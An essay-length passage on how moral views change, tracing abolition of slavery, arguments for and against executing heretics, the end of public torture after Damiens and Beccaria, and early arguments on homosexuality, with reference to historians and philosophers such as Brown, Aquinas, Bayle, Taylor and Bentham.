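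Enslaved people did not need to be persuaded to oppose their own enslavement. The historian Christopher Brown told the podcast 80,000 Hours that they did whatever they could to get out of slavery. They ran away, revolted and set up free communities in the backcountry. But people can want freedom for themselves without opposing slavery for everyone. Brown gives the example of West African princes, some of them prominent slave traders, who were captured and shipped to the Americas. They eventually got home by way of England and went straight back to trading slaves, apparently believing that slavery was wrong only for people of their rank.

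The first opponents of slavery who were neither slaves nor owners often came to the subject while thinking about something else. Gregory was explaining a verse about pride, and the Quakers, a Christian group, were worrying about what it meant to be a Quaker.

In 1688, four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, sent their local Quaker meeting a petition against slavery. They appealed to the rule that people should treat others as they would want to be treated, whatever their descent or colour. They also reminded readers that Europeans at sea feared Turkish ships, whose crews might sell them as slaves. The local meeting found the matter too weighty to decide and passed it up to higher meetings, which did nothing. Many Quakers owned slaves, and had since they first arrived in the Americas.

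Quakers found it unusually hard to silence a critic because they had no priesthood and any member could speak from conscience. Critics of slavery could also appeal to the Quakers' existing belief in peace, simplicity and humility. Slavery conflicted with these values because it needed constant violence, produced great wealth and gave people control over others. Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, describes the refusal to own slaves as a kind of purity test, which helped Quakers who feared that they had become too much like their neighbours. By 1776, 88 years after the Germantown petition against slavery, the Quakers of the Philadelphia region had resolved to expel members who would not free their slaves.

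The journal of John Woolman, a Quaker from New Jersey, records how he came to oppose slavery. In the early 1740s, when he was a young shop assistant, his employer sold a black woman and told him to write the bill of sale while the buyer waited. Woolman felt uneasy but wrote it, then told both men that he believed slave-keeping was inconsistent with Christianity. He spent much of his later life visiting Quaker slaveholders to persuade them of this. His unease seems to have come before his arguments, which is roughly what Yudkowsky's puzzle requires.

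Thomas Clarkson, who became the leading organiser of the British abolition campaign, entered a Latin essay competition at Cambridge in 1785 because he wanted the prize. The question was whether it is lawful to enslave people against their will. The reading horrified him, and after winning he could not stop thinking that someone ought to do something. Of the people in this history, he came closest to following the arguments without knowing where they led, although the man who set the question already opposed the slave trade and probably hoped for a particular answer.

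The Quakers also pass part of a harder test, because their members lost valuable property by following the argument. But the reform succeeded where such losses were easiest to bear. According to Brown, slaves usually made up 5 to 10 percent of the population in the northern colonies and never more than 20 percent, and poor white people did the same kinds of work. In Barbados, where sugar and slavery were the whole economy, a large Quaker community never produced significant abolitionists. Because hardly any Quakers in London owned slaves, they readily agreed with the Pennsylvanians, but they became nervous when the Pennsylvanians asked them to lobby Parliament. Quakers in all these places had roughly the same beliefs, so the differences between them probably reflect how much they stood to lose by acting on those beliefs.

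John Newton's life shows how slowly a person's moral views can change even with complete information. According to the dates in Kelly (2015), *Once Lost, Now Found*, Newton, who wrote "Amazing Grace", joined a slave ship in 1745 and had a religious awakening during a storm in 1748. He later captained slave ships, gave up the trade in 1754 after an epileptic seizure, and became a clergyman in 1764. He did not publish his pamphlet against the slave trade, which he called "a business at which my heart now shudders", until 1788, forty years after his awakening.

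Lewis's explanation doesn't fit Newton well. Newton had seen the chains and the deaths, so a pamphlet could have taught him little about slave ships. He seems to have changed when other people made the subject hard for him to ignore. His later verdict still deserves some weight, because he remembered holding his old outlook and didn't want to return to it, though by then he no longer made his living from the slave trade.

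### Why Britain abolished slavery

In 1787 a small group in London formed a society to end the British slave trade. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed an act to end slavery in most of the empire. Historians have argued for eighty years about why, and the answer affects how much of abolition can be credited to moral argument.

The historian Eric Williams gave the classic economic explanation of abolition in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), arguing that Britain gave up slavery because its Caribbean colonies were becoming less profitable and because free-market ideas gained ground after American independence. Wyman-McCarthy writes in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (2023) that research in the 1970s disproved the claim about profits, while the claim about free-market ideas lasted longer. The main rebuttal was *Econocide* (1977), by the historian Seymour Drescher.

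The philosopher William MacAskill gives some of the figures in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Just before abolition, Britain's colonies produced more sugar than the rest of the world combined. Ending slavery raised the shop price of sugar by about half. The government paid slaveholders £20 million in compensation, equal to 40 percent of its annual spending. Britain also spent almost 2 percent of its national income each year between 1807 and 1867 on suppressing the slave trade. These figures make it unlikely that Britain was simply closing down a failing industry. Brown adds that he knows of no case in the Americas where slaveholders gave up slavery because it had stopped paying.

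The historian David Brion Davis offered a subtler economic explanation. He thought that attacks on slavery helped a rising industrial class to present wage labour as freedom. *Adam Rothman's Visit to the Moral Innovation Seminar* (Pinkard, 2014) recounts the objection of another historian, Thomas Haskell, that this failed to explain why abolitionism arose so suddenly. Haskell suggested that long-distance trade taught people to trace the remote effects of their actions, so that a sugar buyer in Bristol could begin to feel responsible for a whipping in Jamaica. If he was right, commerce started the change partly by making people notice something true, and it would be hard to classify the change as purely drift or purely reflection.

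Brown emphasises politics. In the 1760s and 1770s, American colonists who objected to British taxes began to appeal to natural rights. Anthony Benezet, a Quaker publicist in Philadelphia, asked about the natural rights of slaves. British writers called the colonists hypocrites for demanding liberty while owning people, and the colonists replied that British ships had brought the slaves. Neither side proposed to free anyone, but the quarrel turned slavery from a sad fact about the world into something for which particular people were to blame. Britons who condemned Americans for owning slaves might now show their own virtue by opposing slavery.

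The older arguments against slavery probably did matter, though for a long time they mainly made people slightly uncomfortable. The antislavery movement grew partly out of an exchange of insults, which sounds like drift, but the insults worked only because both sides already suspected that slavery was wrong.

Brown thinks this discomfort is the norm. He describes walking past homeless people on winter mornings in New York, thinking that it shouldn't be this way, and then going to work. He suggests that most moral convictions are like this, and that the rare case in which people act on them is what needs explaining.

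Organised campaigning also contributed much to abolition. The abolitionists collected hundreds of thousands of signatures, promoted a boycott of slave-grown sugar and distributed a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* with 454 people packed into its hold. The diagram made the facts much harder to ignore, though it gave most viewers no new moral principle. People could also sign a petition with little personal sacrifice. Brown imagines a canvasser in Nottingham asking people whether they are for or against slavery, and says that almost anyone there could oppose it without giving anything up. The high cost to the country came later, and Parliament spread it over everyone while compensating the owners.

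The timing of abolition depended on events that had little to do with slavery. War and the fear of revolution stalled the campaign in the 1790s. The ministry that took office in 1806 contained several long-standing opponents of the slave trade, and abolishing the trade was one of the few things its members agreed on before it fell about a year later. The Reform Act of 1832, passed for other reasons, widened the vote and brought in a Parliament much less friendly to slaveholders.

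Enslaved people also helped bring about abolition by revolting. The revolution that began in Haiti in 1791 destroyed the richest slave colony in the Americas. A large revolt in Jamaica over Christmas 1831 helped persuade members of Parliament that slavery was a danger to the colonies. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* fairly criticizes MacAskill for favoring moral campaigners over revolution, war and the buying off of slaveowners, and for never mentioning the Haitian leader Toussaint Louverture. Some British members of Parliament may have voted for abolition to prevent another Haitian revolution, which would not have required them to accept any argument about the likeness of God.

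No single cause seems sufficient. People had argued against slavery for centuries before a movement formed, and centuries of slave revolts had not ended the institution. The new elements in the 1780s were a public that already half-disapproved of slavery, a political reason to say so, and organisers who gave people something to do about it. Brown thinks that almost every abolitionist except Benezet had some other purpose that mattered at least as much to them, such as making religion respectable or, in Clarkson's case, making a name for himself. He doesn't think this made them insincere, which seems right, since people can reach a good conclusion for mixed reasons.

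The change was also smaller than it looks in hindsight, because opposing slavery in 1800 did not usually mean believing in racial equality. Most white abolitionists still believed that Africans were inferior, expected freed slaves to go on working much as before, and rarely asked them what they wanted. The moral difference between Aristotle and the present is therefore the result of several later changes as well as abolition.

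### The "positive good" defence

University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* summarises a lecture on moral progress that the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson opens with Newton's story. She argues that moral argument alone rarely moves slaveholders, because power biases the moral thinking of those who hold it, and they can nearly always find a reply. On her account, social movements change norms by more practical means, including open political conflict and new ways of living that support the movement's claims. Critics of slavery might never have persuaded a planter who insisted that free people would not work, but emancipation tested his prediction.

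Britain alone is weak evidence for such a general claim, since most of the Britons who had to be persuaded owned no slaves. The southern United States is a better test, and criticism seems to have made many slaveholders there more confident that slavery was justified. In the 1780s, leading Virginian slaveholders, including Thomas Jefferson, commonly described slavery as an evil that they did not know how to end. Abolitionist newspapers and pamphlets multiplied in the 1830s, and in 1837 John C. Calhoun of South Carolina told the Senate that slavery was "a positive good".

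Defenders of slavery made fairly elaborate arguments. Ministers pointed out that the biblical patriarchs owned slaves and that Saint Paul sent a runaway back to his master. The Virginian writer George Fitzhugh claimed that northern factory workers were worse off than slaves, because no employer had to feed them when they were old or ill. In an 1850 essay, the professor George Frederick Holmes defended Aristotle's theory of natural slavery. Many others relied on theories of racial inferiority that they presented as science.

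In 1838 Calhoun said that abolitionist agitation had had the happy effect of making southerners look into the nature of slavery and correct their false impressions. Many of them had once thought it a moral and political evil, he said, but that "folly and delusion" had gone. By his own account, he and his neighbours had met a challenge, thought harder and reached a view they were glad to hold, and Newton could have described his own change of mind in much the same way.

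There are good reasons to treat the two cases differently. Calhoun's conclusion protected his property, and it relied on false beliefs about black people that he had ample opportunity to correct. Many southern states made it a crime to teach slaves to read, and southern postmasters kept abolitionist literature out of the mail. People confident in their reasoning would not have needed to do either. The positive-good defence is therefore a poor candidate for a reflected value, although it did not seem like bad reasoning to its defenders.

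White Southerners might have become more committed to slavery in the 1830s even without abolitionist pamphlets. Nat Turner led a bloody slave revolt in Virginia in 1831, and cotton was making slavery more valuable. Still, the pamphlets did not weaken that commitment, and it took a civil war to free the slaves.

### Whether abolition could have failed

If abolition depended on so many lucky events, it might never have happened. MacAskill takes this possibility seriously and asks whether abolition was like electricity, which people were almost bound to use once they had the idea, or like the necktie, which spread around the world, though some other piece of clothing could easily have spread instead.

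MacAskill says it is hard to settle whether abolition was historically contingent, because it happened in essentially a single wave, which leaves no independent cases to compare. He takes the possibility seriously partly because of the lucky circumstances that Brown describes, and partly because there was no steady trend towards free labour. France abolished slavery in 1794, but Napoleon restored it eight years later, and it ended for good only in 1848. In China, several rulers restricted or abolished slavery, but it kept returning until the twentieth century. Serfdom became harsher in parts of eastern Europe after the Black Death, while it was fading in the west. Even after Britain began pressing other countries to follow it, abolition took until 1942 in Ethiopia, 1962 in Saudi Arabia and 1980 in Mauritania. MacAskill also doubts that liberal ideas would have ended slavery through pressure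 for consistency alone, because societies can live with inconsistency for a very long time. The United States, for example, still allows forced labour as a punishment for crime.

Wyman-McCarthy points out that MacAskill and Brown mean slightly different things by contingency. Brown stresses the peculiar conditions after Britain lost America, while MacAskill stresses the choices of activists. Brown thinks the least likely step was that an antislavery movement appeared at all. He thinks that once one existed, and every generation had to argue about slavery again, some kind of legal attack on slavery became far more likely. His confidence seems to vary. He told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century were "very unlikely", but in *Making Sense of Moral Change* he says only that they were not inevitable, and that he is not calling them unlikely or highly contingent.

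People who think abolition was likely anyway usually appeal to industry or to liberalism. Marx treated slavery as a stage that advanced economies outgrow. Aristotle similarly remarked that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves, and machines have since taken over much of the work slaves once did. The historian David Eltis gives more weight to ideas. In his view, once north-western Europeans came to believe that individuals have rights against coercion, consistency pushed them towards abolition.

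Brown answers the industrial argument by arguing that slaves did much more than field work. Slaveholders have used them as servants, soldiers, officials and craftsmen, and very often for sex. Machines replace few of these uses. Even cotton picking in the American South was still done mostly by hand until after the Second World War. Industrial states have also used forced labour on a huge scale. Nazi Germany had about eleven million forced labourers during the war, and the Soviet camps held up to six million people at their peak. Industrialisation might well have made slavery less common, but that would not have been enough to make it illegal everywhere.

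The claim that abolition happened only once is weaker than it looks. Vermont's constitution banned adult slavery in 1777 and Pennsylvania passed a gradual abolition law in 1780, both before the London society existed. Brown himself says that Massachusetts might well have outlawed slaveholding even without the American Revolution. In Haiti, slaves freed themselves by force more than a decade before Britain ended its slave trade, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's statement that no country abolished slavery independently of British example or power. These events were not fully independent, since Quaker networks and revolutionary ideas connected many of them. But they suggest that slavery in the Atlantic world faced opposition from several sources and might still have ended if Clarkson's campaign had failed, though perhaps much later, in fewer places and with more bloodshed.

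In *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, Yudkowsky and fellow AI theorist Nate Soares argue that Christian universalism, the belief that God made all human beings and that they have equal standing before him, helped to end slavery. They would like to think that people could have reached equality without first believing in equal souls, but they don't think history went that way. On their reading, humanity's moral development was fragile, and an AI with a different history should not be expected to repeat it.

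Christianity supplied the language of Gregory's sermon and, much later, of the British campaign. But it had been compatible with slavery for most of its history. Cambridge Papers' *The abolition of the slave trade* notes that most Christians in the early eighteenth century accepted slavery as a fact of life, and that the evangelist George Whitefield, who deplored the cruelty of American slaveowners, owned more than fifty slaves himself. Brown calls this the empirical problem with the religious explanation, since Christians also created slavery in the Americas. The central idea was not exclusively Christian either. The Greek poet who wrote that no one is a slave by nature lived centuries before Christ, as did the opponents whom Aristotle tried to answer. Yudkowsky and Soares may be right that religion turned the idea into a mass movement, but their claim is weaker if they mean that people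 needed Christianity to think of it.

The implications for reflected values depend on whether the idea of human equality was fragile or only its political victory was. If people could have reached the idea only through one particular religion, a society without that religion might have reflected for a long time and still approved of slavery. If the idea was widely available and only the political victory was lucky, most people in a world that still had slavery would partly recognise human equality but fail to act on it. The ancient evidence favours the second possibility, although it comes from a few literate men and covers little outside the Mediterranean.

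## Religious persecution and cruel punishment

If Bernard Williams is right, most Greeks kept slaves without claiming that slavery was just. The Christians who burned heretics, by contrast, thought they were acting justly, and their argument is hard to fault if one accepts its assumptions about God and the afterlife. The gruesome public executions of eighteenth-century Europe also rested partly on beliefs about the order of the world. Many people have since given up those beliefs, which leaves open how much of the moral change remains once that is taken into account.

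### The case for killing heretics

Thomas Aquinas, the most influential Catholic theologian of the Middle Ages, defended the execution of heretics in his *Summa Theologiae* (translated in New Advent's *Question 11. Heresy*). He defined a heretic as a professed Christian who stubbornly holds a false opinion about the faith. He did not count people who were mistaken but ready to give up their error when they found the truth. He thought Christians should not force people who had never accepted the faith to believe, but heretics had made a promise and could be held to it.

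Aquinas argues that heretics deserve death even more than forgers, whom rulers of his time executed. Money supports the life of the body, he reasons, but faith gives life to the soul, so corrupting the faith is much worse than forging money. In his account, the Church is merciful and warns a heretic twice. If he is still stubborn, it gives up hope of converting him and, for the sake of others' salvation, hands him to the secular court to be killed. Aquinas quotes Saint Jerome on Arius, a priest of Alexandria whose teaching about Christ split the early Church. Jerome wrote that Arius was only one spark, but the whole earth caught fire because nobody put it out at once.

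Spelled out, the argument needs roughly these premises:

- A person's eternal fate matters far more than life on earth.
- Losing the true faith can cost someone salvation.
- Heresy spreads, and killing stubborn heretics helps to stop it.
- The Church can reliably tell true doctrine from false.
- Rulers may kill people who do grave harm to others.

Aquinas consistently ranks eternal goods above earthly ones. In his next article he discusses heretics who repent, relapse and repent again. He argues that the Church should give them penance, so that their souls may be saved, but should not save them from execution. If it spared them, they might relapse again and infect others, and other people would feel safer about lapsing. He says that charity does not oblige us to wish someone a long life if that life might keep many people from salvation.

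Someone who accepts all five premises will find the conclusion hard to avoid. Most people today would let a government use force against a man who was knowingly spreading a fatal disease, and Aquinas thought heresy was far worse than any disease. As with C. S. Lewis's witches, much of our disagreement with Aquinas is about what exists.

### Christian replies

In October 1553 the Protestant city of Geneva burned Michael Servetus for his views on the Trinity, after a prosecution led by the reformer John Calvin. Soon afterwards Sebastian Castellio, a Protestant scholar and former friend of Calvin's, published *About Heretics*, which attacks the claim that anyone can identify heretics reliably enough to kill them. He points out that Jews, Turks and Christians all agree that brigands and traitors are evil, because the matter is obvious, but Christians disagree with each other about baptism, free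 will and the Lord's Supper. If those doctrines were as obvious as the existence of one God, he argues, all Christians would agree about them too.

Castellio also thought that burning people contradicted everything Christ did on earth. He asked what would be left for the devil to do if Christ had commanded such things. In a second book he wrote that "killing a man is not defending a doctrine, it is killing a man". This is now his most famous sentence. But *Religion and violence* notes that the book, written in 1554, wasn't published until 1612, so it can't have changed many minds in his own century.

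His own values differed considerably from ours. He did not object to executing brigands, and he wrote that anyone who denies God deserves everyone's abhorrence.

Calvin replied that if disputed doctrines were as uncertain as Castellio said, nothing could be known, not even that God exists. According to Kilcullen and Kukathas in *Bayle & Religious Conflict*, when faced with the worry that Catholics could use the same principle to kill Protestants, Calvin answered that they may not, because the Protestants are right. Courts also punish people who sincerely think the court is wrong, so this answer is less absurd than it sounds. But every church could give it. David Joris, an Anabaptist who wrote to plead for Servetus's life, asked how many people would be left on earth if everyone could kill those he considered heretics. Even Joris would have let the city banish Servetus if he kept disturbing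 the peace.

Both sides also argued from the same parable, in which a farmer tells his servants to leave the weeds among the wheat until the harvest. Bainton (2009), in *The Parable of the Tares as the Proof Text for Religious Liberty*, calls it the main proof text for toleration, and some who cited it argued that we do not know enough to separate the weeds from the wheat. Aquinas had already argued that the farmer's order applies only when pulling up the weeds would also uproot the wheat.

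Pierre Bayle, a French Protestant philosopher, converted to Catholicism at 21 and changed back about seventeen months later. This made him a relapsed heretic under French law, so he fled the country. When he later published an anonymous book against a Catholic historian, the authorities could not catch him, so they imprisoned his brother, who died in his cell in November 1685. The following year, Bayle replied in *Philosophical Commentary on the Words of the Gospel* to the persecutors' favourite text, a parable in which a host tells his servant to "compel them to come in". Goldie explains in *Locke on Religious Toleration* that Saint Augustine had applied the host's order to the Church, and preachers went on doing so for centuries.

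Bayle argues that Christ cannot have commanded anything that reason shows to be wrong, whatever his words seem to mean. Forcing someone's conscience means making him do what he believes God forbids, and Bayle thinks no wrong is greater. Theologians already accepted that an honest mistake of fact can excuse an act. For example, a woman who sleeps with a man she takes for her husband commits no sin. Bayle extends this excuse to honest mistakes about doctrine. In his view, God asks only that people act on what seems true to them, after as much inquiry as seems appropriate, so a mistaken conscience has the same rights as an enlightened one.

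If he is right, heresy loses most of its danger. A sincere heretic who persuades his neighbours does not send them to hell, because God will judge them by their sincerity too.

Kilcullen and Kukathas discuss the awkward consequence that a sincere persecutor also seems to do no wrong. Bayle replied that few persecutors have really searched for the truth, that persecuting people stirs up hatred, which is itself a sin, and that society may in any case keep dangerous people away from power. The last reply is the most convincing. But it allows rulers to restrain a sincere person who threatens others, and Aquinas thought heretics did threaten others, so he and Bayle disagreed mainly about who was dangerous.

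Bayle belonged to a persecuted minority, but many of his fellow Calvinists thought persecution was acceptable if the true church did it. One of them, his former friend Pierre Jurieu, attacked the book and in 1693 persuaded the city of Rotterdam to abolish Bayle's post. Bayle kept to his position despite this, which makes it harder to attribute to self-interest.

The English philosopher John Locke published the best-known case for toleration, *A Letter Concerning Toleration*, in 1689. It gives three reasons why rulers should not try to save souls. Neither God nor the people gave them that job. Force can change what people profess but not what they believe. And even if force could change belief, most rulers would impose a false religion, since they disagree about which one is true. People's salvation would then depend on where they were born.

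The famous argument that force cannot produce belief does not answer Aquinas, who wanted heretics killed only after the Church had given up on converting them. The argument that rulers disagree about religion is much stronger. Even someone who cares only about salvation should hesitate to support a general rule that rulers may enforce religion, if most of them will enforce the wrong one. Kilcullen and Kukathas think Bayle argued more effectively than Locke, because Locke's opponents would never have granted his main premise, that the state exists only to protect worldly interests.

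Locke wanted civil rights for Jews, Muslims and pagans, but he would not tolerate atheists, because he thought promises and oaths could not bind them. Bayle had already argued in 1682 that a society of atheists could survive. They disagreed partly about how people behave, and the existence of peaceful countries with many atheists strongly supports Bayle's view.

These men all still believed in God, the afterlife and the overriding importance of salvation. Castellio denied that the Church could be certain enough to kill heretics, Bayle denied that God punishes honest error, and Locke denied that salvation was the ruler's responsibility. Many people today would instead say that hell does not exist, so a heretic cannot lead anyone there. That reply drops the Christian premises altogether and would have appalled Castellio and Locke.

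### Secular society through the eyes of 1500

A devout Christian of 1500 who visited a largely secular country today would probably be more horrified than Benjamin Franklin, who could at least weigh our medicine against our morals. Someone who ranked goods as Aquinas did would think that no amount of health or comfort makes up for a lost soul. He would see people who never pray raising children who never will, with nobody in authority trying to prevent it, and might well conclude that the devil had won. McGrade (1999) remarks that heresy, which Aquinas thought worthy of death, has become in the liberal West "a more or less serious candidate for theological virtue".

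He too likes peace, good health and kindness to children, so he would understand most of what we care about. But because he thinks something else matters far more, he would condemn our values at first sight, and he probably would not have foreseen them.

Whether he would still reject them after reflection depends mainly on whether he would still believe in God and hell. If he studied the arguments for some years and lost both beliefs, he could stop wanting heretics burned without becoming any kinder. He had wanted to protect his neighbours from damnation, and he would no longer think they were in danger of it.

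If instead his beliefs survived, a secular society would still look like a disaster to him, however long he thought about it. He might come to agree with Castellio or Locke that burning people was wrong, as most Christians since have, and still grieve over the empty churches. The Catholic Church declared religious freedom a human right in 1965 without giving up its belief in hell.

A single change in what someone thinks exists can therefore reverse his judgement of a whole civilisation without changing his concern for other people. But the change in belief would probably also change what he values, not only his choice of means. To a devout person, God is what most deserves love, and worship is good in itself. If he stopped believing, he would lose the object of that love and might find nothing to replace it.

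We also cannot assume that reflection would lead him to agree with us. People who know a great deal and have thought for decades still disagree about whether God exists. Full knowledge would presumably settle the question, but if it showed that hell is real, secular people would have to revise their values.

He might also distrust the exercise itself. Aquinas says that a heretic chooses the suggestions of his own mind over what Christ taught, so a stranger who invited the visitor to think everything through for himself might look like a tempter. Reflected values depend on the standards of reasoning a person accepts, and his might include deferring to the Church. But Bayle observed that theologians who praise revelation above reason still go to great trouble to show that their doctrines do not contradict reason, so in practice they treat reason as the final judge. This is true of Aquinas,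 who lists and answers objections to each of his views. Still, a believer can use reason to understand and defend his faith without ever considering that reason might lead him to give it up.

### Damiens and Beccaria

Aquinas's argument also assumes that forgers deserve to die, which few people now believe, religious or not. Some of our disagreement with him is therefore about punishment in general.

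The usual starting point is the execution of Robert-François Damiens, a servant who wounded Louis XV of France with a knife in 1757. *Discipline and Punish* (Foucault, 1995) opens with the court's sentence and eyewitness reports of the execution. The court ordered the executioners to tear Damiens's flesh with red-hot pincers, burn the hand that had held the knife, pour molten lead and boiling oil into his wounds, have four horses pull him apart, and burn what was left. The horses could not pull him apart, even with two more added, so the executioners cut him up with knives.

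The people in the square showed concern for Damiens. A newspaper reported that an elderly priest edified the spectators by working hard to console him. Confessors repeatedly came up to him between the torments, and he asked them to pray for him. Such concern for a man while others were tearing him apart is bizarre to a modern reader, but it may have seemed natural to people who thought his soul mattered far more than his body.

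In 1764, Cesare Beccaria, a young nobleman from Milan, published *On Crimes and Punishments*, the most influential attack on cruel punishment. He argued that the only purpose of punishment is to deter crime, so any suffering beyond what deterrence requires is useless. He also thought that extreme severity was a poor deterrent, because a small punishment that people are certain they will receive makes a stronger impression on them than a terrible one they hope to escape. He complained that when the state executed people, it repeated in cold blood the act it called a horrible crime.

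Beccaria also attacked the torture of suspects to make them confess. He argued that nobody is a criminal until a court has found him guilty, so the state has no right to punish him before then. He added that a strong criminal may hold out under torture while a weak but innocent man confesses.

Much of Beccaria's argument against cruel punishment is about facts. A judge who wanted Damiens to suffer as a warning to others could accept Beccaria's claims about deterrence without changing his values. But a judge who thought attacking a king demanded a terrible penalty, whether or not it deterred anyone, would need a different reason to give up such punishments.

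The law changed quickly. By Foucault's account, the pillory was abolished in France in 1789 and in England in 1837, and branding in France in 1832 and in England in 1834. Tuscany's code of 1786, which owed much to Beccaria, abolished the death penalty. Foucault writes that the tortured body disappeared from public view within a few decades.

### Other explanations

*The Painful Question* (2010) summarises the legal historian John Langbein's view that the story of Beccaria and his allies ending the torture of suspects is a "fairy tale". In much of Europe, a court could convict someone of a serious crime only with two eyewitnesses or a confession. The rule was meant to protect people from conviction on guesswork. But most serious criminals avoid being seen by two witnesses, so courts needed confessions and used torture to get them.

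Langbein (1977), in *Torture and the Law of Proof*, argues that the rule gradually came to matter less. Courts gained the power to send suspects to the galleys or to prison on weaker evidence, so they no longer had to choose between torturing a suspect and letting him go. Torture had been declining since the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, before governments formally abolished it. Prussia abolished most of it in 1740, before Beccaria wrote against it.

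The dates strongly suggest that torture was already in decline when the philosophers attacked it. But Langbein's explanation covers only torture during an investigation. The rules of evidence did not require Damiens to be torn apart after his conviction. Public torments of that kind mostly ended after Beccaria published his arguments in 1764.

The French philosopher Michel Foucault accepts that punishment changed but denies that people simply became more humane. Just after the account of Damiens's death, he prints the timetable of a Paris institution for young prisoners from about eighty years later. At the first drum-roll the prisoners must get up and dress in silence, at the second they make their beds, and at the third they line up for chapel. The rest of the day is just as strict. Not Even Past quotes him as saying that the aim was "not to punish less, but to punish better". Public torture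 was rare and unreliable, and it sometimes made the crowd pity the criminal, whereas the prison could control every hour of a great many lives.

Beccaria's own proposal gives Foucault's account some support. He wanted to replace execution with lifelong forced labour, partly because he thought people would find it more frightening. But Foucault's account works better as a description of what replaced torture than as an explanation of why people came to find torture disgusting. Foucault himself says that judges grew ashamed of inflicting punishment, which is hard to explain if only the technique changed. Someone can also accept everything he says about the prison timetable and still much prefer it to torture with pincers.

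The historian Lynn Hunt puts more weight on feeling. In *Inventing Human Rights* (2007), she argues that eighteenth-century readers learned a new kind of sympathy from novels written as letters, such as Samuel Richardson's *Pamela* and Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Julie*, which let them share the inner lives of servants and other people unlike themselves. People were also coming to think of each body as separate and private. On this view, Beccaria persuaded readers who already felt that a criminal's pain was like their own. Hunt's best example is Voltaire's response to the case of Jean Calas, a Protestant whom the authorities in Toulouse tortured and broke on the wheel in 1762. Voltaire wrote at first about religious bigotry and turned against torture itself only some years later.

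It is hard to test whether novels did this. They sold well at the right time, but so did many other things, and most of the people who watched executions had never read *Julie*. Sympathy for tortured bodies was also older than these novels. Castellio described heretics whose persecutors lashed them to the entrails, sprinkled them with salt and burned them over a slow fire, and he plainly expected his readers to be sickened. Perhaps more people felt that way by 1780. If novels made readers notice pain that had always been there, Hunt's explanation, like Thomas Haskell's account of trade and slavery, includes some learning as well as drift.

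### Taylor's test for a rational change

Even if historians agreed about the causes, we could still ask whether the change was an improvement in understanding. In *Explanation and Practical Reason* (1989), the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor offers a way to tell. He thinks people despair of moral argument because they expect it to start from principles that any opponent must accept. He suggests looking instead at the move from one view to another. The move is rational if we can plausibly describe it as a gain in understanding but cannot plausibly describe the reverse move that way.

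In the simplest case, the change of mind itself removes an error. Joe does not know whether he loves Anne, because he resents her and has vaguely assumed that nobody resents a person they love. Once he sees that the two feelings can exist together, he realises that he does love her. He trusts his new opinion because he knows he reached it by clearing up a confusion, and going back would mean becoming confused again.

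A new view can also explain the failures of the old one. Followers of Aristotle believed that a moving object needs something to keep pushing it, so they searched for whatever pushed a cannonball after it left the cannon. Galileo's physics explained both the ball's flight and why they never found anything pushing it.

Taylor's third kind of case involves a success that the old view gave people no reason to expect. Before Galileo, educated people thought that understanding nature meant grasping one's place in a meaningful order, and they expected little from tinkering. They could have dismissed a few clever machines, but not the whole of modern technology, because everyone already accepts that being able to do things with something is one way of understanding it.

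Taylor compares the end of executions like Damiens's with this last case. In his view, our ancestors thought that pain mattered but that other things mattered more. They believed that human society mirrored an ordered cosmos, so a crime damaged that order and punishment had to undo the damage. An attack on the king was an especially horrible crime, so it required an especially horrible punishment. Once people stopped believing in such an order, nothing was left to outweigh the ancient and ordinary reason not to hurt someone. To go back, they would have to believe in the cosmic order again, which Taylor thinks modern science has made very hard to do rationally.

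Taylor does not discuss heresy, but his test fairly clearly favours part of the shift towards tolerating it. Persecutors could recognise for themselves that every church claiming the right to kill heretics gave its rivals an excuse to do the same. Castellio and Bayle could explain why the killing never settled religious disputes, whereas Calvin could only repeat that his side was right. Tolerant countries also survived, despite many confident predictions that they would collapse. Someone who understands these points would have to ignore them to return to persecution.

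The test is much less informative about the loss of faith, because an atheist can describe it as the removal of an error and a believer can describe it as forgetting, in which people grew rich and comfortable and stopped thinking about death.

The most serious objection to Taylor is that almost anyone can describe his own change of mind as the correction of a mistake. John C. Calhoun described the southern turn to defending slavery this way. Taylor can reply that such a story must also rely on something the other side cannot honestly deny, and that Calhoun's fails because it depended on false beliefs about black people. But this reply is weaker in the case of Damiens. The success of physics shows that we can predict how cannonballs move without asking what they are for. It does not refute the idea that criminals deserve to suffer. Plenty of people who accept all of modern science, and don't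 seem to be confused about the cosmos, still feel that a murderer deserves to suffer.

Taylor sees some of this difficulty. He says that our final judgement depends on whether it was rational to give up the old cosmology, and concludes only that the change in punishment can "perhaps" be justified. He also accepts that people had other reasons for the change, some possibly as sinister as Foucault thought.

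The timing also fits poorly with Taylor's argument if we read it as a historical explanation. Damiens died seventy years after Isaac Newton published his *Principia*, so several generations of educated Frenchmen had accepted both the new physics and executions like his. Taylor's test can show that people had a good reason to stop torturing criminals in public, but not that they stopped for that reason.

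## Attitudes to sexuality in repeated surveys

Researchers have surveyed American attitudes to homosexuality for more than fifty years, in some cases questioning the same people several times. This makes it possible to check how many individuals changed their minds and, to a lesser extent, why. Nobody polled the people who lived through the abolition of slavery or the end of public torture, so historians have to guess what most of them thought.

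### Bentham's unpublished essay

The arguments are much older than the surveys. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote *Offences Against One's Self* around 1785, when English courts could still hang men for sodomy, but the essay first appeared in print in 1978. Bentham, a utilitarian, judged laws by their effects on happiness. He wrote that he had been tormenting himself for years to find a good enough reason for punishing sodomy so severely, and had found none.

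He starts by asking whom the act hurts. If both partners are willing, it causes no one pain and gives both pleasure. If one is unwilling, it is a different offence, which he calls a kind of rape. Other people have nothing to fear, since the act involves only those who choose to take part. The example might encourage imitators, but that matters only if the act is harmful.

Bentham then responds to other writers' claims of harm. Montesquieu thought sex between men weakened the men who had it. Bentham replies that it was common among the Greeks and Romans, who had a reputation as tougher and braver than any modern nation. Voltaire worried that the human race would die out if everyone did it. Bentham thinks food supply limits population, and that men could keep up the numbers with less than a hundredth of their sexual activity. He adds that if the danger to population justified burning these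 men alive, then monks ought to be roasted over a slow fire. He takes the worry that women would lose husbands more seriously, but he expects this to happen to few women, because men also marry for children, company and family alliances.

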